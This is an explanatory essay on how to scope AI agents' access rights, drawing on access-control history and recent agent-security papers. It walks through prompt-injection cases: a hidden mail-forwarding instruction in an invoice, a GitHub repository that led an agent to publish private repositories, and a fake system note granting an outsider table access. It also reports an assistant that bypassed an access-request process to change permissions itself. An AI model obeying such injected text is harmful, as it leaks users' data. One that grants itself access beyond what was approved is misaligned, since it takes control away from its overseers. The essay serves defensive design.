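# How to scope the rights of AI agents: by user, by task, or by the moment

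## What rights an AI agent holds, and why they can be misused

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software, such as a mail service, a file store, a web browser, or a payment system. They act on real accounts, so the agent needs rights, also called privileges. Each right is a permission to perform an operation on a resource, such as sending mail from a particular person's account. Deciding how broad those rights should be is a problem in access control, a branch of computer security that took shape decades before language models.

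*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools, and a context, which is the running text that the model reads. The context begins with the developer's instructions (the system prompt, which lists the available tools) and the user's request. After reading the context, the model produces either a tool call or a final answer. A tool call is a request to a program or service with its arguments, such as "send message" with a recipient and a text. Software around the model executes the call and appends the result to the context, and the model reads the whole context again. This loop repeats until the model produces a final answer.

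Suppose Maya asks her assistant to "add up this month's invoices and email the total to my accountant". The agent has to look up an address, read some messages and send one. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, would count each of these steps as a tool invocation, because each makes a system outside the model read, write or transmit something. Under their definition, a read needs authorization just as a payment does, though the stakes may be far lower.

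### Tokens and scopes

A model can't act on a mailbox just by producing text. A call succeeds because the software that runs the agent sends a credential with it, and the mail service accepts that credential. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization determines whether that party may take the requested action. Verifying that a request came from Maya's assistant does not establish whether Maya wanted the message sent.

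The usual credential is an access token, a string of characters that a service issues after Maya signs in and consents. The agent's software presents the token with each request, so it never needs her password. A token carries scopes, which are labels for the kinds of operation it permits, such as reading or sending mail. Scopes are coarse. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope like "email.send" does not specify the recipient, the content or the task. A token that lets the agent write to the accountant therefore lets it write to anyone. A static API key, another common credential, is even coarser, because anyone who holds it can use it, and the service cannot distinguish a call the owner intended from one that an attacker induced.

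*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that connects to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects in repositories, using a classic token with the "repo" scope. The token gives the agent about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, which requires only two read-only tools on that repository. A narrower token is available and would have been enough for this task, but the user's next task may be to repair a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve a different repository.

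### Least privilege, and why organizations settled for roles

The GitHub token looks too broad by a standard that dates from 1975. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They mainly wanted to limit the damage from an accident or error, which can do only what the program's rights allow. Least privilege also makes suspected misuse of a right easier to investigate, because few programs hold that right and only those need to be examined.

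Practice still falls far short of the principle. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, in which identities used 1% of the permissions they held, and a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% of them over-privileged. Neither figure is about AI agents, and the first comes from a company that sells into this market, but they give an idea of how permissions are already granted in the kinds of systems agents are entering.

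Organizations accepted this because fitting rights to each task would take too much work. Many times a day, an administrator would have to work out what each employee needed for a task, grant it, and take it back afterwards. Role-based access control avoids that work. Ferraiolo, Cugini and Kuhn (1995), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), described how administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "accounts clerk", and make people members of those roles. A change to a role then applies to all its members at once. According to NIST's archived page *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, the model became the predominant one because it lowers the cost of administering security.

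NIST's 1995 bulletin *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control* presented roles as a way to get least privilege, which it described as "often difficult or costly to achieve" with less precise systems. The bulletin uses "job" to mean a position someone holds, rather than a task someone completes, as Saltzer and Schroeder had used it. The minimum set of rights is therefore the minimum for that position's functions, so an accounts clerk who spends the morning on one invoice keeps the rights to all of them.

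Companies have carried the same arrangement over to agents. Noyan (2026) writes in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that many companies give an agent a static set of credentials at deployment, with every permission the employee's role might ever need. Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), also criticizes this practice and contrasts those permissions with what an individual task requires. Noyan thinks the old excuse for broad permissions no longer holds, because an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a program could fit the rights to the task without an administrator.

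*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares an agent with an Android app. The app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can declare the permissions it needs, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether the declaration is accurate. An agent has no such code to inspect. If a user tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker that the work is finished, the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but access nothing else. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the policy must change again, and by then the agent's context may contain text from strangers.

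An unused right does no harm by sitting there. The harm comes when someone gets the holder to use it.

### Hardy's compiler

The classic case of this comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and involves no AI. Hardy described it in *The Confused Deputy* in 1988, calling it "a nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. Customers who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler its own right, the "home files license", to write any file in SYSX, its home directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory,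 in a file called BILL. A customer who had learned that file's name entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler's license allowed it to write there. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Every component had worked as designed. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but customers have good reasons to put output there. It could refuse SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some people may legitimately write there. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Meanwhile, the system's rules on when a program may open a file kept growing, and the last version Hardy wrote down had fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

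Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its own licence, with no way to indicate which one to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two, and authority over things other than files worked by other mechanisms. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that each identify a resource and authorize its use. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name. A customer with no right to BILL would have no ticket for it, and the compiler would use its own ticket only for STAT.

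Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the story to four conditions. Write Priv(p) for the set of privileges that a party p holds, where each privilege is a pair (o, r) of an operation and a resource. A confused deputy occurs when, for some user U and some deputy D,

- (o, r) is not in Priv(U);
- (o, r) is in Priv(D);
- U sends D a request;
- D performs (o, r) as a consequence of that request.

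At Tymshare, U was the customer, D was the compiler, and (o, r) was (write, BILL). Under the definition, D can be any kind of program.

### Prompt injection

An agent easily meets these conditions because it holds rights and takes in text from people who lack them. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker hides instructions in content that the agent will read, and the agent follows them. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy. They note that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a channel through which anyone can send it instructions.

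The agent's loop is vulnerable because the user's request and the text of a stranger's email enter the same context, and the model computes its next action from all of it. Conventional systems have defences against a similar confusion. For example, a processor can mark a region of memory as data and then refuse to run anything stored there as code. Kim and colleagues find no equivalent separation in language models, where any part of the input can affect the output. They add that agents by default have full access to all their tools at every step, including after an attacker's text has arrived. Hardy's compiler could be misused only through a field for a file name, but an agent can be misused through any sentence it reads.

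Parkinson and colleagues recount a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. The agent could do this because it had the broad token described above, and a token restricted to reading the one repository would have prevented it.

Training the model to ignore such instructions helps, but Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that it is enough. If a guard makes the right decision 99% of the time, attackers can search for the inputs it gets wrong. Their more fundamental objection is that agents are useful partly because they take new instructions from what they read. An agent must follow a tool's documentation to use the tool, and an agent summarizing one issue may find that it depends on another and sensibly summarize both. They argue that an attack differs from these cases in where the instruction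 came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have poor means of establishing the origin.

An attacker can misuse an agent by feeding it false information, without giving it any orders. Kim and colleagues describe this as "data injection". For example, a user asks for a news summary by email, and the agent includes a phishing link from a page its search returned.

### Maya's invoices

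Maya's mailbox holds 10,000 messages, twelve of which are from this month and labeled Invoices. One of her 400 contacts is her accountant. Nobody foresaw that one of the twelve invoices would contain no figures, only a link to a file in a shared drive. The job takes 15 tool calls: one contact lookup, 12 message reads, one file read and one send. One of the invoices contains a hidden instruction for the agent to forward Maya's mail to an outside address.

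| Right | What the job uses | What a token for the whole account opens |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a contact | the accountant's address | all 400 contacts |
| Read messages | 12 messages | all 10,000 messages |
| Read files in the shared drive | one file | every file Maya can open there |
| Send mail | one message, with the total, to the accountant | any message to any address |

The job needs 0.12% of the mailbox. If the agent held only the rights in the middle column, the hidden instruction would fail even if the model obeyed it, because the agent could not send anything to the outside address. With the whole-account token, the forwarding succeeds. Narrow rights would not prevent every misuse. If a supplier pads an invoice, the total will be wrong, and the agent will send it to the intended recipient using only rights it should have.

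The middle column is also much easier to write down afterwards than beforehand. Maya's sentence points to the contact, the invoices and the message to the accountant, but not to the file in the shared drive. The agent learns of that file by reading an invoice, and it comes across the instruction to forward her mail the same way. Both actions are prompted by outside text and Maya mentioned neither, but the agent should use the file and should not forward her mail.

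Checking Maya's own permissions does not separate these actions, since she may both open the file and forward her own mail. In Gallo's terms, the mismatch appears only if U is whoever wrote the hidden text, but the mail service receives only a valid token and a request to send, with nothing to identify that person. Should each of the agent's rights depend on the person it serves, the task it was given, or the step it has reached?

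## Three ways to scope a right, and how to tell them apart

User-based privilege is a right the agent has because the person it serves has it. Maya may read her mail, so her assistant may read it too. Intent-based privilege is a right the agent has because its task requires it. Adding up this month's invoices requires reading them, but not deleting them. A run-time grant is a right the agent receives during the task, for one step or subtask, and loses afterwards. For example, the assistant might get permission to send a single message once the total is ready.

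Parkinson and colleagues define a right as an operation paired with a resource, like Gallo's (o, r), and use "grant" for the decision that confers it, so one grant may confer several rights. Two agents can hold the same right on different grounds. If one has Maya's whole-account token and the other has permission only for the invoice job, either can email the accountant. When Maya asks for something else, only the agent with the token can still send mail.

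### Names in use

These distinctions have no settled vocabulary. South (2025) calls rights that come from the person "delegated authority" in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, and calls the technical pattern behind them "on-behalf-of." For rights that come from the task, South uses the term "intent-based authorization," as do Sinha and Zaharia in *Permission isn't purpose*. Banerjee (2026) uses "intent-based access control" in *When "Who Are You?" Is No Longer Enough*, and "task-scoped authorization" is another common name.

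"Just-in-time access" is the least reliable of these labels. According to Noyan, in existing enterprise tools it means a time-limited credential that someone requests and a person or workflow approves. That procedure doesn't derive the permissions from the content of the task. But *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarizes a draft framework from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, whose grants are both "just-in-time" and "intent-declared".

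The same system can be classified in two ways. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) describes Conseca as generating task-specific policies for agents, which suggests intent-based privilege. Noyan describes it as generating a policy just in time, whenever the agent attempts an action, which suggests run-time grants.

Sources also differ on the opposite of "intent-based." Help Net Security's *Securing agentic AI with intent-based permissions* contrasts it with "action-based" permissions, which list allowed operations such as reading and writing. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) uses "user-level permissions" for a mechanism that can enforce the user's intent, so the term is closer to intent-based privilege than it sounds. "User-based" and "intent-based" are best understood as plain descriptions of where a right comes from.

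### Three substitution tests

The names are unreliable, so classifying a right by what makes it change is safer. R(u, t, s) is the set of rights the agent holds when it serves user u on task t and has reached step s. Each test varies one of u, t and s and keeps the other two fixed.

- User test: change the user and keep the task. A right that changes is user-based.
- Task test: change the task and keep the user. A right that changes is intent-based.
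- Step test: keep both and move to the next step. A right that changes is a run-time grant.

More exactly, a right (o, r) in R(u, t, s) is user-based if there is some other user u′ for whom (o, r) is not in R(u′, t, s). The other two tests have the same form. One trial in which the right changes is enough to show that it depends on the user or the task, but one trial without a change proves little, because two accounts clerks may have identical access, and summarizing a file requires the same right as translating it. It is best to try users with different access and tasks with different needs.

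If Maya's assistant holds exactly the rights its job needs, its right to send mail depends on the user, the task and the step. If her colleague Tom makes the same request, his assistant can send mail from his account to his accountant, but it can't send from Maya's account. If Maya asks only for a list of this month's invoices, her assistant has no right to send anything. If she makes her original request, her assistant can send mail only for the last of the 15 calls, and not while it looks up the contact or reads the invoices.

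These results belong to a particular design. Other designs give the agent a right to send mail that depends on fewer things:

| How the assistant gets the right to send | Tom asks instead of Maya | Maya asks only for a list | The agent moves from reading to sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| An account of its own, the same for all users | no change | no change | no change |
| A whole-account token for the person asking | changes | no change | no change |
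| That token, limited to what the task needs | changes | changes | no change |
| The same limits, with sending open for one call | changes | changes | changes |

The assistant with its own account fits none of the three definitions, because its rights are standing rights of the agent. Parkinson and colleagues distinguish this kind of authority, which an organization issues to the agent's own identity, from authority that a user delegates.

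A single credential can record all three dependencies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a token that contains the person's name, the task, the tools and kinds of action granted for it, the permitted outside destinations, a budget and an expiry. ZITADEL, a vendor of identity software, asks whether someone delegated the action "for this user, for this purpose, at this moment".

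Keeping the task fixed is harder when the meaning of a request depends on who makes it. "Email the total to my accountant" refers to a different accountant when Tom says it. If the task is the sentence itself, the permitted recipient changes with the user. If the task is to write to the first user's accountant, only the sending account changes. Both readings are valid, but a tester has to choose one before running the user test.

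Some rights also depend on factors the tests don't cover. Li (2025) recounts that access control began with static allow-or-deny rules and later took into account context such as the user's role, location and the time. A right limited to office hours may be the same for every user, task and step but still depend on the time of day.

### Who grants a right, and when it ends

If the tests are impractical to run on a live system, four other facts help show how a right is scoped: who grants it, on what evidence, when it lapses and who can revoke it.

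| | User-based privilege | Intent-based privilege | Run-time grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | An administrator or owner gives it to the person, who delegates it | The person approves the task, or an owner approves a template for it | A component outside the model, or a person who answers a prompt |
| Evidence | The person's identity and consent | The request and the user's own selections | The state of the task and the exact call |
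| When it lapses | When the person loses it or withdraws the delegation | When the task ends | After use, at expiry or on early release |
| Who can revoke it | The person or the administrator | The person, by cancelling the task; the template's owner, for later runs | The component or person that granted it |

The evidence is often the easiest of these to inspect. In an on-behalf-of flow, as South describes it, the token identifies both the user who delegated authority and the agent that received it. It shows whose rights the agent is using, but not for what purpose. IntentCap, a prototype described in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026), instead uses the user's own message as evidence. The files the user selected, the destinations the user named and any explicit approvals set the limits of the agent's authority, and text inside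 a document can't add a destination.

A run-time grant needs evidence about the operation itself. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* describes a first implementation that checked only a digest of the declared intent, so an attacker could get approval for one operation and run another. A later version accepted the same approval more than once, and its measured blocking rate was 77.8%. The rate rose to 100% when each approval worked only once.

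A right's scope determines when it lapses. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) says that a token for reading files in one task should not work in the next, and that the agent should have to ask again even if the next task needs similar access. Rights for a single step have a precedent in Unix, where the command sudo lets an ordinary user act briefly with higher privileges. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) uses sudo as one of the models for agents.

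One approval prompt can produce rights with different lifetimes. PromptQL's *User-authorized Multiplayer AI* describes a prompt with three choices. Allowing only the current action creates a run-time grant. Allowing the action for the rest of the run creates a right that starts at a step and lasts until the task ends. Always allowing it creates a standing right that belongs to that user and carries over into unrelated work, although the user may have been thinking only of the current task.

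### Roles and tasks

A role is a property of the person, so rights that come from a role are user-based. The agent's rights change if an engineer replaces an accounts clerk as the user, but not if the same clerk has a different task. Intent-based privilege can grant different rights to two requests that the same clerk makes a minute apart.

Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate the difference with an agent that checks data quality. It has three tools, which read a table, post to a dashboard and grant other people access to a table. The agent needs the last tool because it also handles access requests on other jobs, so removing it from the agent's role would break legitimate work. In the demonstration, a user asked for a quality check on a customer table, and a text field in the table contained a fake system note telling the agent to give an outside "auditor" access. With only the identity check in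 place, the agent complied, since its role permitted it to. They then attached a declared purpose to the session, and the software refused the grant, allowed the read and asked a person to approve the dashboard post. This is a vendor's demonstration of one attack on its own product, but it isolates the effect of the declared purpose, because the identity, the tools and the injected text were the same both times.

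*SkillScope* (2026) makes the same observation about skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent can load. If a user asks for a report that analyzes a software repository, includes details of the local machine, and is sent to a configured address, collecting and sending those details is part of the task. The same actions by the same skill are excessive if the user's task didn't call for them.

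Noyan used requests to an invented company with six departments to estimate how much access an agent keeps when it is limited by role. The baseline agent had all fifteen possible permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk. Restricting the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a classifier, a small language model that predicts the necessary permissions from the text of the request, raised the reduction to 84.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the benefit because it includes removed permissions that the task needed. The recommended version of the classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of the test requests.

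An organization could in principle create a role for every task, such as "totals the July invoices". Roles would then no longer differ from task-scoped rights, and they would no longer save the administrative work that made them attractive.

### Whose intent

In intent-based privilege, "intent" means the user's intent, as expressed in a request or an approved description of the task. Auth0's *Intent, Not Just Permissions* distinguishes this from the agent's intent. The two are easy to confuse, and some proposals use both. Banerjee's version of intent-based access control checks whether the agent has a verifiable declared task and whether the requested permission is within the minimum that task needs. It also compares the agent's sequence of actions with the pattern expected for that task, and revokes access if they diverge.

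That comparison is a form of monitoring, and it is useful because checking each permission separately may miss how an agent combines them. Banerjee recounts an incident at an unnamed retailer, where an agent could legitimately read transaction records and write to a staging ledger, and combined the two in a way no one would have approved. But an estimate of what the agent is trying to do is a poor basis for giving it a right. Once Maya's assistant has read the hidden instruction and started to follow it, its aim is to forward her mail, and a rule that gave it whatever its current aim required would let it do so. Silverlock makes the same objection in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, arguing that inferred intent can inform a judgement of risk, but that an attacker can shape it through the same text that steers the agent.

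The model may still help put the user's intent into a usable form. In Sinha and Zaharia's system, the agent drafts the policy from a plain-language description, a person approves it, and the agent can't widen it afterwards. Noyan's classifier reads the task description but not the agent's reasoning. Noyan concedes that the classifier will grant too many rights if an attacker has altered that description.

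The user's intent also doesn't make an action permissible. Maya may sincerely want her assistant to read a colleague's mail. *How Agents Ask for Permission* notes that permissions must sometimes keep an agent from doing what the user wants, because users need limits too.

### A need that appears midway

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that users can't specify every permission in advance because new sub-goals emerge as the agent works. On this view, surprises like the linked file in Maya's shared drive are normal.

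Suppose the agent receives the right to read the file when it finds the link. This is a run-time grant by the step test, since the agent did not have the right one call earlier. It is also intent-based by the task test, since an agent that only had to count the invoices would never need the file. Both labels are correct because the step test concerns when the agent got the right, while the task test concerns why.

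The result also depends on where a designer draws the task's boundary. Parkinson and colleagues propose that an agent start with a small baseline of rights and request more within an envelope its owner set beforehand. If the file is inside the envelope, reading it requires a run-time grant. In Silverlock's model, authority beyond the original limits requires a newly authorized task, so the same read would belong to a different task and the step test would find nothing. Zheng and colleagues set a stricter standard of evidence in IntentCap, where the selected objects must come from the user. The agent presumably couldn't read a file that only an invoice mentions until Maya selected it.

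The tests classify a right without showing that the agent ought to have it. If the system had also granted the hidden instruction's request to forward Maya's mail, the step test would have identified that as a run-time grant too. (Whether such grants should widen the agent's rights at all, or only narrow them, is a separate question of design.)

### A standing request

The task "Keep my inbox in order" never ends. An intent-based right lapses when its task ends, so this one never lapses, and its lifetime alone doesn't distinguish it from a user-based right. The task test still does, because if Maya had asked for a weekly summary instead, the agent would have had no right to move or delete anything.

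The label "intent-based" is a poor guide to the risk in this case. Keeping an inbox in order could involve filing, deleting, unsubscribing from or perhaps replying to any of 10,000 messages and every new one. Rights that cover all of this are intent-based but nearly as broad as the whole-account token.

Dividing the request into smaller tasks would give each one an end point. Silverlock counts each new event and each daily run of a schedule as a new task, so every incoming message could start a short task with its own rights. But a stranger's email would then trigger the task and supply some of its details. Someone still has to decide in advance what an incoming message may cause the agent to do.

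ZITADEL describes another way long tasks go wrong. A session grew so long that the software condensed the agent's context, and the summary left out the user's original instruction. The agent carried on with the same access. The limit existed only in the conversation, so changing the instruction would not have changed the agent's access. The task test would have exposed this weakness beforehand.

### A scheduled job

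Silverlock's main example is a finance agent. Every night it collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to a channel. The task test works well here because the task is written down in an approved template, which lists the permitted operations. Each run gets at most ten minutes. Sinha and Zaharia likewise fix an autonomous agent's purpose when its owner designs it.

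The user test is harder to apply, because no user is present. PromptQL argues that an unattended run should carry the identity of its author, the person who scheduled it or wrote its trigger. Silverlock's design likewise limits each run to the authority of the person or system that initiated it. On this view, changing the user means changing the author. If the author moves to another department and loses access to a ledger, the job should fail that night.

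That may be the right result for security, but an organization might not want its accounts to depend on whether one employee stays in the job. South discusses agents that work for days or weeks on tasks such as setting up a new employee's equipment and accounts. Tokens tied to a user's session expire too early for this, so South recommends giving the agent a durable identity, separate from the person who started it. South also warns that such an identity is a valuable target for attackers. The user test may then give different answers at different times. If the agent's identity received its rights from Maya at the start and keeps them independently, the rights change if Tom replaces her before the setup, but not if he replaces her a month later.

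### A shared assistant

When several people talk to one agent in a team channel, there are two common ways to decide whose authority it uses. PromptQL calls them "self-authorized", where the agent has one account and everyone shares its access, and "user-authorized", where it acts as the person currently directing it. Under the user test, replacing Alice with Bob changes the agent's rights only in the user-authorized design. PromptQL sells the user-authorized kind and supports it with arguments, not measurements, but its main objection to the self-authorized design is sound: anyone who can join the channel can use the agent to reach systems they can't access themselves.

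An agent that acts for one person at a time can still show others data that only that person may see. In South's example, a chief financial officer's agent answers questions in a shared channel. The agent may retrieve salary data because the officer may see it, but everyone in the channel can read the answer. A cautious design gives the agent only the rights that all members share, in Gallo's notation the intersection Priv(Alice) ∩ Priv(Bob) ∩ …. The user u is then a group. Adding a member can reduce the agent's rights but not expand them, and replacing a member may have no effect if another member's rights were already the limit.

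The tests don't help once information is in the agent's context. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. After using those figures to summarize a discussion for Alice, the agent can answer a question from Bob using what it has already read. This takes no new tool call, so no right changes and the user test detects nothing. Storing Alice's answer and reusing it for Bob has the same effect. Silverlock suggests labelling every retrieved item with the authority under which the agent obtained it and checking the labels against whoever is asking, but knows of no widely deployed system that does this end to end. For now, a shared agent can keep each person's work separate or restrict itself to the rights they have in common, but both options remove some of the shared context that made it useful to the team.

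## User-based privilege: rights inherited from the person served

The simplest way to give Maya's assistant its rights is to let it use hers. She already has an account, her mail provider has already settled what the account can do, and nobody has to write a separate policy for the agent. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

1. Maya may send mail from her account.
2. She may have someone else send it for her.
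3. The agent sends mail at her request.

Therefore the agent may send mail as Maya.

Most people would accept the same reasoning for a human secretary, and it works for the one message Maya wants her accountant to have. It is a much weaker reason to let the agent do everything her account allows.

Maya's permission to send mail is easy to check, because the mail service keeps a record of it. But such records only show what an account can do, which may be more than anyone decided its owner should be able to do. Parkinson and colleagues note that excess rights persist because most people who hold them never use them. Suppose an administrator gave Maya access to a personnel folder for a project and forgot to revoke it. Nothing happens as long as she never looks there, but her assistant inherits the access and might search the folder for a missing invoice.

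### Rights that Maya cannot pass on

Some rights at work, especially the right to approve, should not pass from a user to an agent. If a company requires Maya to confirm every large payment, it wants a person to look at the payment, and an agent that confirms it with her rights defeats the purpose. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by a product manager who builds enterprise agents, points out that an approval record means nothing if the agent can click its own approve button. For riskier requests, it recommends a confirmation that the agent cannot produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a login key on the person's own device) or a biometric check.

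Maya is allowed to pass on only some of the rights she holds, and the argument for inheritance supports giving the agent only those. An agent that uses her full login gets the rest as well. The organization has to decide which rights she can delegate, and the system that receives the agent's call has to enforce that decision.

### Actions that Maya did not request

The agent does not act at Maya's request when it follows someone else's instructions. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state this condition exactly. For each action, they ask which pieces of text worked as instructions for it, and who supplied them. A signed-in user is an authenticated supplier, while a web page or an outside email is an unauthenticated one. Let a be the agent's action and o the objective in the user's prompt. H(a, o) is 1 if the action serves the objective, given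 what the agent has done so far, and 0 if it does not. An indirect prompt injection occurs when

- at least one supplier of the instructions behind a is unauthenticated, and
- H(a, o) = 0.

Both conditions hold if Maya's assistant obeys the hidden text and forwards her mail. When it opens the linked file, an outside invoice has again prompted the action, but reading the file helps to total the invoices, so H is 1 and no injection has occurred. Siu and colleagues give the example of a recipe with an instruction to bake something at 350°F, which the agent should follow.

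Siu and colleagues' account is less settled where outside text influences a choice within the task. In one example, a user asks an agent to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains text telling the agent to pay with a particular saved card. Paying serves the objective, so H = 1, but they still call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. Yet the payment counts as secure under their formula for a secure action. The formula requires H = 1 and adds a condition on the suppliers, but an unauthenticated supplier satisfies that condition whenever H = 1, so the condition never excludes anything.

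An agent can also go beyond what it was asked to do without any outside text prompting it. In a test described in Biometric Update, an assistant could file requests for access to company systems. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the access request and tried to change the permissions directly, which nobody had told it to do.

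A mail service has no good way to detect either problem, because the token is valid in both cases. Siu and colleagues present functions like H as ideals that real systems can only approximate, for example by using another language model as a judge.

Even if all three premises hold, they justify sending only the message Maya requested, while a token for her account lets the agent send any message until the token expires. The premises also show only that the agent may send mail *for* Maya, and it would take a further argument to justify sending it *as* Maya, so that the mail service can't tell the two apart.

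### Tokens that identify both Maya and her agent

OAuth is a widely used framework for issuing access tokens. *RFC 8693* adds an extension called token exchange, which supports both impersonation and delegation. Under impersonation, any service that receives the token cannot distinguish the agent from Maya within the rights the token covers. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token shows that it is acting for her.

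For Maya's assistant, an exchange with delegation would work as follows:

1. Maya signs in, and the agent's software obtains a token that represents her, called the subject token. It may contain a field named "may_act", which identifies the agent as a party that may act for her.
2. The software sends the subject token to the authorization server, the service that issues tokens, along with an actor token that represents the agent. It can also specify which service it wants to call and which scopes it wants.
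3. The server validates both tokens, applies its own policy, and either refuses or issues a new token.
4. The software presents the new token to the mail service, which can read both identities from it.

The new token might contain these fields:

```
{
  "sub":   "maya@example.com",
  "act":   { "sub": "mail-assistant" },
  "aud":   "mail-service",
  "scope": "mail.read mail.send",
  "exp":   1791331800
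}
```

Here "sub" is the person whose rights are in use, "act" is the agent, "aud" is the service that should accept the token, and "exp" is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. If the software sends no actor token, delegation is impossible, and a new token with Maya as its subject lets the agent impersonate her.

These fields offer limited protection. The "may_act" field identifies who may act for Maya but not which of her rights they may use, so it does not mark the boundary of D(Maya). Scopes restrict the kinds of operation, but each scope applies to every service in the request. Jones and colleagues describe the requested rights as the Cartesian product of the scopes and the services. If the assistant requests read and write access to both the mail service and the shared drive, it requests four rights, including writing to the drive, which the invoice job never needs.

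The exchange also leaves the old and new tokens largely independent. If the server revokes Maya's original token, the agent's token may keep working, because Jones and colleagues let each implementation decide whether revoking the first also revokes the second. This weakens the idea that an inherited right ends when the person loses it. Short lifetimes reduce the problem. In one of their examples, the party in the agent's position receives a token that lasts 60 seconds. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes because one party may abuse the rights it receives from another.

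Support for delegation is still patchy. Whether a token identifies both the user and the agent depends on the authorization server that issues it. One individual's draft for a standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), notes that existing specifications provide the "act" field but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different kinds of token. Two companies could both support delegation and still interpret each other's tokens differently.

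### An agent with its own account

An organization can instead give the agent its own account, much as it would for a new employee. According to Parkinson and colleagues, industry guidance recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity and a specific scope. They explain that the scope is hard to keep specific because a general-purpose agent takes on varied tasks, selects its tools as it works, and discovers new subgoals. An administrator who wants every supported task to succeed therefore has to grant more rights than most tasks need. If the agent serves several people, its account must also cover what each of them may request, so the agent can easily end up with rights that some of them lack.

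Hardy's compiler was in the same position. Siu and colleagues describe the resulting attack using a set R of permissions, where the pair (x, y) means that x may access y. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent accesses a target resource for an authenticated user and

(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to "show me all employee salaries." The employee has no access to the human resources database, but the agent does, because it performs administrative tasks. If the agent runs the query, the employee learns everyone's salary. A user can carry out this attack by asking for something the agent can reach, without hidden text or an outsider's help.

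Inheritance rules this out. If the agent can access only what its user can, then (user, target) is in R whenever (agent, target) is, so the two parts of the condition can't both be true. The employee's agent is refused access, just as the employee would be.

For this to work, the database must check the employee's rights. Jones and colleagues describe a form of delegation in which a service uses its own credentials and adds an annotation identifying the person it acts for. If the database checks only the credentials, the agent can still retrieve the salaries.

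The condition is also coarser than Gallo's version, because its pairs don't include the operation. Suppose a manager may view salaries but not change them. The pair (manager, database) is in R, so the condition doesn't detect an agent that raises someone's salary at the manager's request. Gallo's pairs contain an operation and a resource, so they distinguish viewing from changing. A system that relies on inheritance needs to compare operations as well as resources.

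### What the GitHub token left open

In the GitHub attack described earlier, the user had access to the private repositories that the agent published. The pair (user, target) was therefore in R, so the condition for a confused deputy never held.

Whether inheritance prevents confused deputies therefore depends on the definition. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) applies the term whenever injected content steers an agent into using its legitimate authority for an attacker's goal. That definition includes the GitHub attack, which Siu and colleagues would classify as an indirect prompt injection. A product that prevents every confused deputy in Siu and colleagues' narrower sense could still let an agent publish its user's private files.

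The agent's GitHub token opened about 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, so for a user with 25 repositories it would permit about 1,000 combinations of tool and repository. Summarizing the issues of one repository takes two of them, both read-only. (This is only a rough count, since some tools may not act on a particular repository.)

Most of those combinations are harmless on their own. Parkinson and colleagues attribute the danger to three things the agent had at once: private data, text from untrusted sources, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them would have prevented the publication. A developer may well need all three, but not all of them for a task that only summarizes issues.

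A token that identified both the user and the agent would not have stopped the attack either. GitHub could have logged that an agent made the calls, but they would still have succeeded unless GitHub had given the agent fewer rights than its user.

### What agents do with rights they don't need

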